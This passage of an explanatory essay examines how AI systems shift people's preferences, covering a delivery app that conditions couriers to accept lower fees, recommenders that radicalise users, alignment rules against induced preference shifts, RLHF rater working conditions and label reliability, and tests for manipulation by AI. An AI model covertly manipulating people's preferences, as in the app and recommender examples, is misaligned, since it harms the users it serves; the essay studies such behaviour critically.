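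One worry is that the firm would do the choosing, and could decide that a well-informed courier would be happy with £4. But governments already put some standards ahead of what individual workers will accept. A minimum wage, for example, applies even to someone who would gladly work for less. It is easier to defend than a complete theory of what the courier should want, because it covers one narrow matter and elected legislators can change it.

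### When every possible self agrees

Carroll and colleagues designed the unanimity rule, ParetoUD, so that nobody has to decide which influence is legitimate. It lets a system change someone only if the whole course of events is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could come to hold. If several policies pass, the system must choose one for which no other passing policy is better by one of these sets of preferences and at least as good by all the others.

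The rule protects Bob, whose normal self objects to every conspiracy theory, but it does so by stopping the system from doing anything. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would often recommend inaction in real life, because inaction always satisfies it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if no action satisfies it, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

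With the courier, the rule can fail in the opposite direction. If inaction means that she has no job, almost any job may look better than inaction. If riding is worth her while for anything over £3.50, a fee of £4 passes, but so does £3.60. The requirement to pick an unbeaten policy would help her if only her preferences counted, since all her possible selves want more money. But the firm is the app's main principal, and if its profits count too, £3.60 is also unbeaten, because a higher fee makes the firm worse off.

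A courier used to £6.50 might rather stay at home than ride for £4, and under this rule her objection would block the £4 offers. But her objection counts only if the app could have led her to expect £6.50. A firm that capped every fee at £4.50 from the start could never have led her to expect that much, so the rule would be easier for it to satisfy.

### What would it mean for the app to do nothing?

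These results depend on treating inaction as the absence of the app. If the baseline were instead the app as it was when she joined, £4 would compare badly with the old £5. But this baseline makes the old terms the standard even if they were bad. If the app had launched at £3, a rise to £3.20 would count as a benefit.

The baseline could also be a decent human dispatcher, or a published fee that is the same for everyone. These seem like fairer baselines than having no job, but only because we already have a view of how a firm should treat couriers, and the formal model can't supply that view. Carroll and colleagues defend inaction as a useful idea for theoretical analysis, and add that people should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define. For the courier, that would mean checking a proposed change against several baselines. A pay cut would need a good defence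 if it were better for the courier than having no job but worse than the old terms, the dispatcher and the published fee.

### Do preferences from before the job deserve more weight?

There are good reasons to take the courier's first-day preferences seriously: the app hadn't shaped them, and the firm gains if she abandons some of them. But on her first day she had never tried flexible hours and didn't know which jobs were quick. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform both what people know and who they are. Holding someone to her current values may keep her from such experiences.

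Outside influences shaped her earlier preferences too. If she came to the app from badly paid night shifts, she might have started with a minimum of £3. Giving that figure extra weight would hold her to the lowest expectations of her working life.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, who proposes that a person whose values change should weigh the values of her past, present and expected future selves together. Bob's figures show how much depends on the weights. Three pushes total −300 by his normal preferences and +300 by his converted ones. If the final self gets a weight of w and the original self gets the rest, pushing scores

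−300(1 − w) + 300w = 600w − 300

If the system does nothing, Bob's current and later selves are both the normal Bob, so the score is 30 whatever the weights. Pushing him scores higher if w, the weight on his later self, is more than 0.55. With equal weights, the system leaves Bob alone, but giving his later self slightly more weight, perhaps because people tend to get wiser, is enough to justify converting him.

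It may be better to weigh each change by what caused it. If the firm caused a change and profits from it, the new preference is weak evidence of what the courier would want from a system that served her. Her drop from £5 to £4 would count for little unless there was another good reason for it, such as that she had learned the £4 jobs take half as long. Her liking for flexible hours is less suspicious, although the firm also saves money if it doesn't have to guarantee shifts. This approach checks her current preferences against her first-day ones without requiring the system to serve the first-day ones.

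### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that alignment should be about satisfying preferences. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, so a preference is evidence of what someone values, but can be poor evidence. The courier may like flexible hours because she wants to collect her daughter from school. If the school opened an after-school club, she might go back to preferring fixed shifts without caring any less about her daughter.

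They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role. A system with a narrow task should meet the standards for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant might ask Derek why he wants to be a poet and warn him that he could hate it, as a sensible friend would. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe in their own paper that people generally help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

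The comparable role for delivery software is a dispatcher. Most people would probably agree that a good dispatcher shares out the well-paid jobs and doesn't mislead couriers about what a trip is worth. Software that withheld the £6 jobs until a courier got used to £4 would violate that norm, even if she came to accept it. This rule has an advantage over most of the previous ones because nobody has to work out how her preferences would have developed without the app.

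But someone still has to decide what the norms are. Dispatchers who kept the best jobs for their friends may have thought this was part of their role, and a delivery firm might say its software's role is to get food delivered as cheaply as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its norms. They also argue for different norms for different systems, instead of one powerful AI that serves the combined preferences of humanity. Couriers, restaurants and customers don't need to share a view of the good life to agree that an app should show the fee before anyone accepts a job. This answer is less convincing when one party can impose its terms, as a firm often can when people need the work.

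### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran think that AI will inevitably affect what people want, so they ask how to govern its influence. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Under their proposal, a system would try to improve a person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, while respecting five constraints on how it changes her.

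| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of her preferences don't conflict too much over time |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she doesn't regret too much of what happened |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far from where they would have been under a chosen baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual beliefs, where they feed into her preferences, don't become less accurate |
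| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open |

Some of these constraints can be satisfied in undesirable ways more easily than it seems. For example, a courier who works every evening to support her family, and misses them, has a conflict between her goals and her values. She could resolve it by finding better hours, but also by no longer minding the time away from them. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob would approve of his conversion after it happened. The other constraints would have to prevent it.

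Of the constraints, bounded influence bears most directly on slow pay cuts. Suppose the courier's minimum would have stayed at £5 under the baseline but falls by 5p a week under the app. A speed limit of 10p a week would never stop this, and after 20 weeks she would accept £4. Kanwal and Tran describe one of their two limits as a limit on speed, but their formula caps the gap between her minimum and the baseline at each moment. A 10p cap on that gap would stop the app in the third week, when the gap reached 15p. Their other limit caps the sum of the weekly gaps. A £1 cap on that sum would stop the app in the sixth week, since 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 + 30 = 105p.

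Epistemic integrity may be the most practical of the five for a delivery app, because it doesn't require a no-system baseline. Researchers could ask couriers what they think they earn per hour after costs, compare the answers with the couriers' records, and see whether the errors grow over time. Protecting epistemic integrity wouldn't prevent every unwelcome change, since a courier can know exactly how little she earns and still get used to it.

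Someone has to choose the 10p cap, the £1 budget and the £5 baseline, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. They call their constraints one possible set and leave the baseline and the tolerances open. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable if the person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction or discrimination. They argue that every designer of an influential system already makes such choices, usually without stating them, and that other people can examine and dispute a stated limit. Stating the limits would improve on current practice, but if the firm sets them, it can set them at whatever level its software already operates.

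### Keeping up with changing values

Values also change across whole societies, and an assistant that has learned what its user used to care about may slow her adjustment to those changes. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of this. It represents a person's values, her assistant's estimate of those values, and current social conditions as three points in the same space. At each step, her values move a fraction w of the way towards those that suit current conditions and a fraction α of the way towards her assistant's estimate. The assistant's estimate then moves a fraction λ of the way towards her values.

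If conditions change at a steady rate and other people have no influence, her values end up behind by

(1 + α/λ) / w steps

Tomašev and colleagues set w at 0.05 by default. Without an assistant, α is zero and she is 20 steps behind. With their defaults of 0.1 for both α, the assistant's pull, and λ, its update rate, she is 40 steps behind. If the pull rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. If the pull stays at 0.1 and the assistant updates five times as fast, she is only 24 steps behind.

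In simulations that added social influence and random variation, people whose assistants had a strong pull on them also coped badly with sudden changes. After one very large shock, those with a weak pull (0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong one (0.5) got stuck and kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them. The researchers call this a trust trap. They conclude that aligning an assistant with a fixed picture of someone's values risks locking those values in, and that assistants should adapt.

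The conclusion follows largely from the assumption that some set of values suits current conditions best and that people do better by moving towards it. If every app in town cuts its fees to £4, the best-adapted courier in this sense is the one who stops expecting £5, and an assistant that reminds her of the old rate is holding her back. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that they make no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. But someone then has to decide which changes an assistant should help people adapt to, and the model can at most show the downsides of each choice over time.

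Fast updating also has a danger that the model can't show, because the simulated assistant only pulls people towards their own past values. A delivery app might instead pull the courier towards whatever saves the firm money. If it also updated its picture of her every day, it would treat each drop in her minimum as her latest preference.

### Bargaining before the software arrives

If every proposal needs someone to decide which influence is acceptable, the people a system will affect could help decide. They would have to do so early, because the system may later change what they ask for. Trade unions already make a similar demand for other reasons. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, calls for workers to have a say before employers introduce new technologies.

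Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover whether to introduce it and how to design it. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives rights to information and consultation, but only in platform work. Aloisi and De Stefano want the planned Quality Jobs Act to set a common minimum for all workplaces, including risk assessments before a system goes live and a duty to suspend harmful systems. At the end of November 2026, the responsible commissioner hoped that the European Commission would adopt the proposal for the Act in early December.

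Many firms say that they already consult. In the OECD's survey of managers, the figure was 63%, but according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, they mainly consulted other managers. (TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD.)

In German firms, the works council that employees elect to represent them could do more. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* proposes giving works councils checklists, co-determination plans and a moderated dialogue in which the two sides specify what an algorithmic system should do. For the courier's app, the specification might state that refusing a job won't affect later offers. She would be agreeing to a rule about how the software treats her, which is easier to judge in advance than how two years of using it will change her.

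### What happened when firms consulted workers

Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, tested whether this kind of consultation can produce an agreement. The participants used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers could alter in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design it. The consultations could lead to a design that, in the participants' judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

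Aloisi and De Stefano summarise this as showing that consultation preserved productivity and improved job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which rests on what the parties thought of the agreed design. The experiment also took place in firms with works councils, where employees already had an organised voice, and Milanez calls for further studies with more participants, sectors and countries. The experiment shows that the two sides can find a design they both like, but it did not test whether workers who help design a system are less likely to lower their expectations under it.

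Larger-scale evidence that collaboration can change what firms do comes from outside algorithmic management. *Collaboration workplace practice adoption and performance* (2026) reports a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, in which researchers encouraged owners or managers to work with employees on safety. Safety training increased, and accidents became rarer and less severe. However, firms and workers both want fewer accidents, while their interests overlap less on whether an app may learn the lowest fee each courier will accept.

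Workers' power matters more in that kind of conflict. TUAC reports evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. In the United States, Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* surveyed unionised workers about their experience with contract clauses on these tools and, as its title indicates, presents the contracts as a source of protection. In both cases, though, workplaces with strong unions may already have been better places to work before the software came. The evidence also concerns working conditions, and a clause that limits surveillance could make a job more bearable without affecting what workers come to want.

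Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, compared negotiations in several countries and found that they worked better where employers could not easily leave, where institutions supported a collective voice for workers, and where unions included different kinds of workers in their campaigns. *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector*, a case study from Germany, also uses differences in workers' power to explain how much say couriers get in the software that manages them.

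### Could the courier bargain?

If talks with the firm fail and it leaves town, the courier has no job. Having no job was the baseline that made £3.60 acceptable under the unanimity rule, and it would also weaken her in negotiations. A bargain is fairer if she has something better to fall back on, such as unemployment benefit, a rival app or a legal minimum that the firm can't negotiate away. The law therefore has to settle part of the question before any bargaining starts.

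Taking part can also change people's preferences. The OECD recommends consulting workers partly because it aids adoption of the tools, which suggests that workers who have been heard are more willing to accept the result. That may be reasonable if consultation has improved the design. But Burawoy's operators also became committed to rules by playing under them, and couriers who spent six months helping to write a pay formula might defend it for similar reasons. Comparing their fees and hours with those in towns where couriers weren't consulted would help show whether consultation had improved their terms or only made them like the terms more.

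Timing is also a problem, because couriers who bargain before the launch don't know what the app will be like, and those who bargain two years later may have got used to it. A contract could deal with both problems by expiring after a year, so that the firm needed a new agreement to keep using the software. The couriers' side could then include people who had quit and people about to start, and it could bring a record of what everyone had asked for in the first negotiation. If the current couriers no longer asked for £5, they would at least have to explain why to the people who still did.

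## How reliable are the preferences that raters supply?

Many of the paid raters whose choices train chatbots in RLHF work under software much like the couriers'. It assigns them tasks, times them, checks their work and sometimes suspends them. If this affects which answers raters choose, the reward model learns that effect along with the raters' actual preferences.

### A rater's working conditions

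AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Some of those surveyed wrote or moderated content, while others compared search results or rated chatbots' answers. They worked for 28 contractors, such as Telus and GlobalLogic, which supply labour to larger companies, including Google.

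The workers earned a median of $15 an hour, but two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available.

Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. On some projects at Outlier, another company that hires people to train AI, a task expired when the timer ran out and the worker was paid nothing for it.

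Contractors also check the quality of raters' work. A Telus worker said his employer scored him every week on quality-control tasks. Automated systems often flag workers who miss their targets, and 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing.

The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The union was also campaigning, and in the press release for the survey, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), its president called on data workers to "join the fight". The results are better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are.

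### Checking answers that have no right answer

A contractor can easily check whether a rater has labelled a photograph of a cat correctly, but it is harder to check whether she honestly prefers one poem to another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a careful rater's choice as a random draw from the views of the whole population, and a careless rater's choice as a coin flip.

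Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A careful rater will then agree with a careful expert 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A rater who flips a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time whatever the split, so agreement with the expert hardly distinguishes the careful rater from the coin-flipper. If 95% of people prefer A, the careful rater's agreement rises to about 90%. Because so many comparisons are closer to the 60% case, Liu and colleagues propose checking raters against their own earlier answers instead.

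Companies can also mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know, and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to find suitable ones. If the model gives answer A a probability P of beating answer B, its certainty is

|P − 1/2|

A comparison with P = 0.97 scores 0.47 and might make a good golden question, while one with P = 0.55 scores only 0.05. In an experiment with 90 annotators, those who got every golden question right were also more accurate than the rest on the other comparisons. Ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the first answer, are easy to spot, and the gap in accuracy between those who passed them and everyone else was smaller.

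Raters can adjust their effort to the checks. Suppose a bonus requires 80 correct answers out of 100 golden questions, which are questions with known answers. Someone who would get 95% right by working hard can ease off to 85% and still pass more than nine times out of ten. In Liu and colleagues' theory, as the number of checks grows, raters facing a fixed pass mark reduce their effort so that their accuracy falls closer to that mark.

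Letting a reward model choose the questions is also circular, because earlier raters' choices then determine which answers earn later raters a bonus. If the earlier raters overvalued long answers, the model may be most certain about comparisons in which one answer is much longer, and new raters would learn to overvalue length too. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the questions, which would help unless the experts had the same bias.

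### How checks and timers could shape the labels

Suppose a new rater prefers short, direct answers but keeps failing checks where the longer, more polite answer counts as correct. She may start to choose the polite ones because she needs the work. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". A reviewer who wasn't an expert in business had marked down this worker, who was. Instead of dealing with an appeal, managers often advised doing more tasks to raise the average.

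Screening raters can change the labels without changing any rater's choices. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes how OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers tended to reject people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 60 like short answers and each agree with the researchers on 85% of the test questions. The other 40 like detailed answers and each agree on 70%. If the company required at least 75% agreement, it would reject all 40. The labels would then show a strong preference for short answers, although nobody had changed their mind.

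Raters in a hurry may also judge answers by what they can see at a glance. According to *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, some users may vote without reading both answers carefully and rely on length, tone or formatting. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared answers that the researchers had made better or worse. They tended to pick the better ones, but about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length. The better answers also tended to be longer, so the annotators may have been responding to quality rather than length.

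Neither finding shows whether tight time limits make people rely more on length. There is also little research on tiredness. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that no earlier work had examined how preference judgements change as people spend longer on the task. Timers plausibly affect labels, but testing this would require giving randomly chosen raters more time and seeing whether their choices changed.

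Lack of expertise could have a similar effect. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't check the chemistry in an answer may judge it mostly by how well it reads.

### What are raters for?

Whether these influences are a fault depends on what the developers want from raters. Coyne distinguishes three models. In the first, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the second, they provide evidence, and in the third, they have authority to decide how the system should behave. The table divides the evidence model in two, because evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks.

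| What raters do | Who should rate | Should developers screen out people who disagree with them? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Only if the disagreement shows a lack of knowledge |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | No |
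| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | No |

The 75% rule suited InstructGPT because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", so raters who learned to choose what the researchers would have chosen were doing their job. The same rule would be a serious mistake in a project meant to learn what the public finds offensive, because it would remove many of the people whose views differed from the researchers'.

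In 2022, researchers at Anthropic instead mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They did not select workers for agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. Coyne classifies this as evidence. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which Coyne thinks made the workers' judgement less independent, though it may have been necessary in practice.

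Mixing the models can leave raters unsure what to do. OpenAI asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose idea of harm raters should use. One rater might apply company policy, another her own views and a third what she thinks most people believe. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Developers can also mislead the public by selecting raters who agree with them and then presenting the labels as independent judgement. This could make the developers seem less responsible for the chatbot's behaviour than they are.

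When a tight timer leads raters to prefer long answers, that preference is a fault on any of these models, unless the designers want longer answers. Whether a change in a rater's own taste matters depends on her job. If she is meant to extend the designers' judgement, it makes little difference whether she has come to share their taste or is only applying it. The change matters a great deal if she is supposed to represent the public, because she may no longer be typical of the people she represents.

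### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect genuine preferences. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up their minds while answering. The researchers looked for signs of this in two public datasets.

In the PRISM study, people scored chatbots' replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and in 14 the person had constructed one on the spot. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as not reading the reply, and one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions are weak evidence about raters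 in general, because the researchers chose cases where people had contradicted themselves, and the classification was their own interpretation.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request that used different technical terms.

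To test whether inconsistency affects majority decisions, Ghafouri and colleagues first sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance among the same number of her scores chosen at random

If a rater's scores have a variance of 100 within a theme and 400 across random prompts, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary about as much within the theme as across random prompts.

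The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if the majority scored it above the midpoint. They compared the results for all raters with those for raters of below-median inconsistency. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they report 17 flipped prompts using only the more consistent raters and 11 using only the less consistent ones. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random error that would average out.

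But this ratio may penalise people for making distinctions. Suppose two raters score a request for a stranger's home address and a question about how schools store grades. One gives both 90, and the other gives them 90 and 20. If their scores vary equally overall, the second rater will look less consistent on privacy, even though the two requests differ. The 18.6% is therefore good evidence that majority verdicts depend on which raters developers keep, but weaker evidence that filtering brings those verdicts closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

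### The same choice three days later

Asking people to repeat the same choice is a more direct test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that use personal information about them. After three days, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

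Because the sample was small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. The scale also let people rate the answers as about the same, so some of those who didn't repeat their choice may not have reversed it. The participants were also judging answers to their own questions, rather than working for a rating contractor with a timer and a pass mark.

Even an exact figure of 68% would have more than one explanation. If we ignore ties, people who have firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and flip a coin for the rest will repeat their choice 36% + 64%/2 = 68% of the time. So will people who lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Most of the labels contain no information about preferences in the first case, whereas every label contains some in the second, and collecting more would reveal which answer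 people tend to prefer.

Consistent ratings can still be a poor guide to what people will want later. A rater might like a friendly answer every time she sees it but eventually tire of the chatbot, as many people did in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### A proposal to audit raters' working state

Working conditions could also affect labels by changing raters' moods. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that comfort them immediately and validate their feelings. Some raters spend hours reading about abuse or self-harm, for example, and might then reward reassurance more than they otherwise would.

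Their model starts with p₀, the probability that an unaffected rater prefers the comforting answer. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability by δ, the average becomes

p₀ + fδ

With p₀ = 50%, f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the average is 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the extra 3 percentage points. Fitting the usual reward model to 53% instead of 50% gives the comforting answer a reward about 0.12 higher than the alternative's, and training can magnify this gap. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

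These figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference raters' states changed in this way or that any such change entered a model's training data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Preference datasets typically record the prompt, the two answers and the choice, and often the time. They rarely include reliable rater identities, and usually leave out workload, breaks and what the rater had read earlier that day.

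The proposed audit looks in chatbots' answers for signs that raters' moods influenced training. If they did, validation should increase mostly in replies to people in distress, not in replies to factual questions. A planned pilot would use three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model. It would test whether the measures of validation are reliable, but it can't establish that raters' moods caused any difference between the versions, partly because GPT-4o, not a human, supplied preference ratings for part of the training. A company with full records could test the idea more directly by checking whether the same rater's choices shift as her exposure to distressing material builds up.

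### Noise, instructions and changed preferences

Suppose a rater initially prefers short answers, but after six months she regularly chooses long, polite ones. If this were only noise, her choices would vary without a steady trend. If she has learned what her employer wants, she will choose long answers at work but still prefer short ones when she uses a chatbot herself. If her own preferences have changed, she will choose long answers in both settings.

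Either of two systems could have caused such a change. She may have learned from the checks to care about politeness, much as some drivers seem to have learned to care about their ratings. Or she may have got used to the style of the chatbots whose answers she reads all day.

Existing data can show some of the noise, as the retest and the repeated items in PRISM do on a small scale. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that more widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two ratings of the same answer by the same person, so developers can't use repeat ratings to estimate how noisy those datasets are.

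Written instructions and selection rules can show that a developer intended to shape the labels, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The labels don't show whether a rater agreed with the instructions or only followed them, because raters normally give one answer and don't record their own preference separately. None of the datasets or experiments here shows an induced preference shift. Showing one would require comparing the same raters' own preferences before and after the work, against a no-system baseline.

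A contractor could collect this evidence fairly cheaply. It could hire 200 raters and choose by lottery which half starts now and which half starts in six months. Outside researchers would show everyone the same 50 pairs of answers before anyone starts, and again just before the second group does. They would ask each rater which answer the guidelines favour and, separately, which one she would prefer to receive. As in the 40-town experiment, the contractor would not see the replies, and the researchers would keep following raters who left. If only the first group got better at applying the guidelines, the raters had learned the job. If the first group's own preferences also moved towards long, polite answers, and the waiting group's did not, the work had changed what they wanted from a chatbot.

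## How could manipulation of these people be detected?

Suppose a contractor ran the lottery with 200 raters, and only those who had started work came to prefer long, polite answers. The work would then have changed their preferences, but that alone wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated them. Someone who reads thousands of chatbot answers may develop a taste for a certain style. Whether a change counts as manipulation also depends on how it came about and, on some definitions, whether it left the person worse off.

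### Four features of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The delivery software that withholds £6 jobs from a courier until £4 seems normal to her can illustrate all four.

The software has an incentive to change the courier if changing her raises its score in training. An engineer can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for any path from the software's actions to its score through a person's state of mind. Here, the software's offers affect the courier's idea of normal pay, which affects the number of jobs she accepts, which is the score. (The 2024 model of changing preferences used a broader definition of incentive that also counts side effects.) The firm can inspect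 the scoring rule and the training data, but outsiders usually can't. Even a clear incentive doesn't prove that the software acts on it, because the software may never have learned the strategy in training.

A system has intent, in this sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. It doesn't have to be conscious. One proposed test is to check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The firm could retrain the software on simulated couriers whose idea of normal pay never changes. If the new version stopped withholding £6 jobs, the old one had probably withheld them because doing so changed couriers' idea of normal pay. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests we could also infer it from what the designers wanted, what the product is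 for, or what effects someone could have foreseen.

Influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They call it persuasion if the courier knows what the software is doing and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree. Researchers could roughly measure covertness by asking couriers to predict the app's next offer, since people who understand a system should be better at predicting it. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to tying manipulation closely to covertness, because guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden. For example, an app that tells a courier "Hungry families are counting on you" whenever she tries to log off is openly pressuring her to keep working.

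A system harms a person if she would have been better off had it acted differently. To establish this, researchers need an estimate of how she would have fared without the system and a view of what is good for her. Lost earnings are fairly easy to count, but people will disagree more about whether becoming content with less harms her.

Incentive is the easiest of the four features to observe, at least for the firm. Asking couriers questions can give some idea of covertness. Researchers have to infer intent and harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

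### Why asking people is not enough

Asking people whether they have been manipulated may not reveal it, because successful manipulation can also change their answers. The more completely a system changes someone's standards, the less likely she is to complain. Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would say afterwards that he was glad to have seen the videos.

Asking can also produce false alarms. People tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so a courier who hears "Has the app made you accept less?" may say yes when it hasn't. She may also misunderstand how the app works, and even its designers may.

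Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they would like to behave in future, such as how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. If the courier said in January that she never wanted to get used to £4, her contentment in December would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of manipulation, because her January answer may have been badly informed. Companies also have a conflict of interest, since a social network has little to gain from helping people spend less time on it.

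### Predicting the change before release

A company could instead try to predict how a new system would change people before anyone uses it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this.

They start with records of which items a recommender showed each user and which ones the user chose. They train a model on these records to estimate the user's preferences at each moment. Nobody can observe the preferences directly, so they use a formula to convert each estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, which they compare with the actual choice. Like the one Jiang and Sinchaisri used for delivery orders, the formula gives more appealing items a higher probability of being chosen.

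The model can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. It estimates a user's current preferences, lets the new recommender offer some items, simulates the user's choice and adds it to the history. Repeating this many times forecasts how the recommender would change people's preferences.

Next, the researchers compare the forecast with preferences they consider safer. They use two benchmarks: the user's initial preferences, and those she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random. The second is a rough substitute for having no recommender. For each benchmark, the gap is

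gap = sum over all steps of (appeal of the chosen item now − its appeal under the benchmark preferences)

Suppose a video scores 8 by a user's current preferences but would have scored 3 if she had been seeing random videos. That video adds 5 to the gap. If she would have liked it just as much after seeing random videos, it adds nothing.

Finally, the researchers train the recommender to earn engagement while keeping both gaps small. Subtracting a third of each gap from engagement gives

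E − (E − I)/3 − (E − R)/3 = (E + I + R)/3

where E is the appeal of the user's choices by her current preferences, I is their appeal by her initial preferences, and R is their appeal by the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. The penalty therefore amounts to giving all three equal weight, as the researchers did in their experiments.

They tested the method on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. Some preferences made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards those preferences, but it did so much less when the penalty was added.

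| Total appeal of users' choices | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By their current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. Without it, users ended up choosing items that would hardly have appealed to them at the start. The higher sum is less impressive than it looks because the recommender with the penalty was trained to maximise it.

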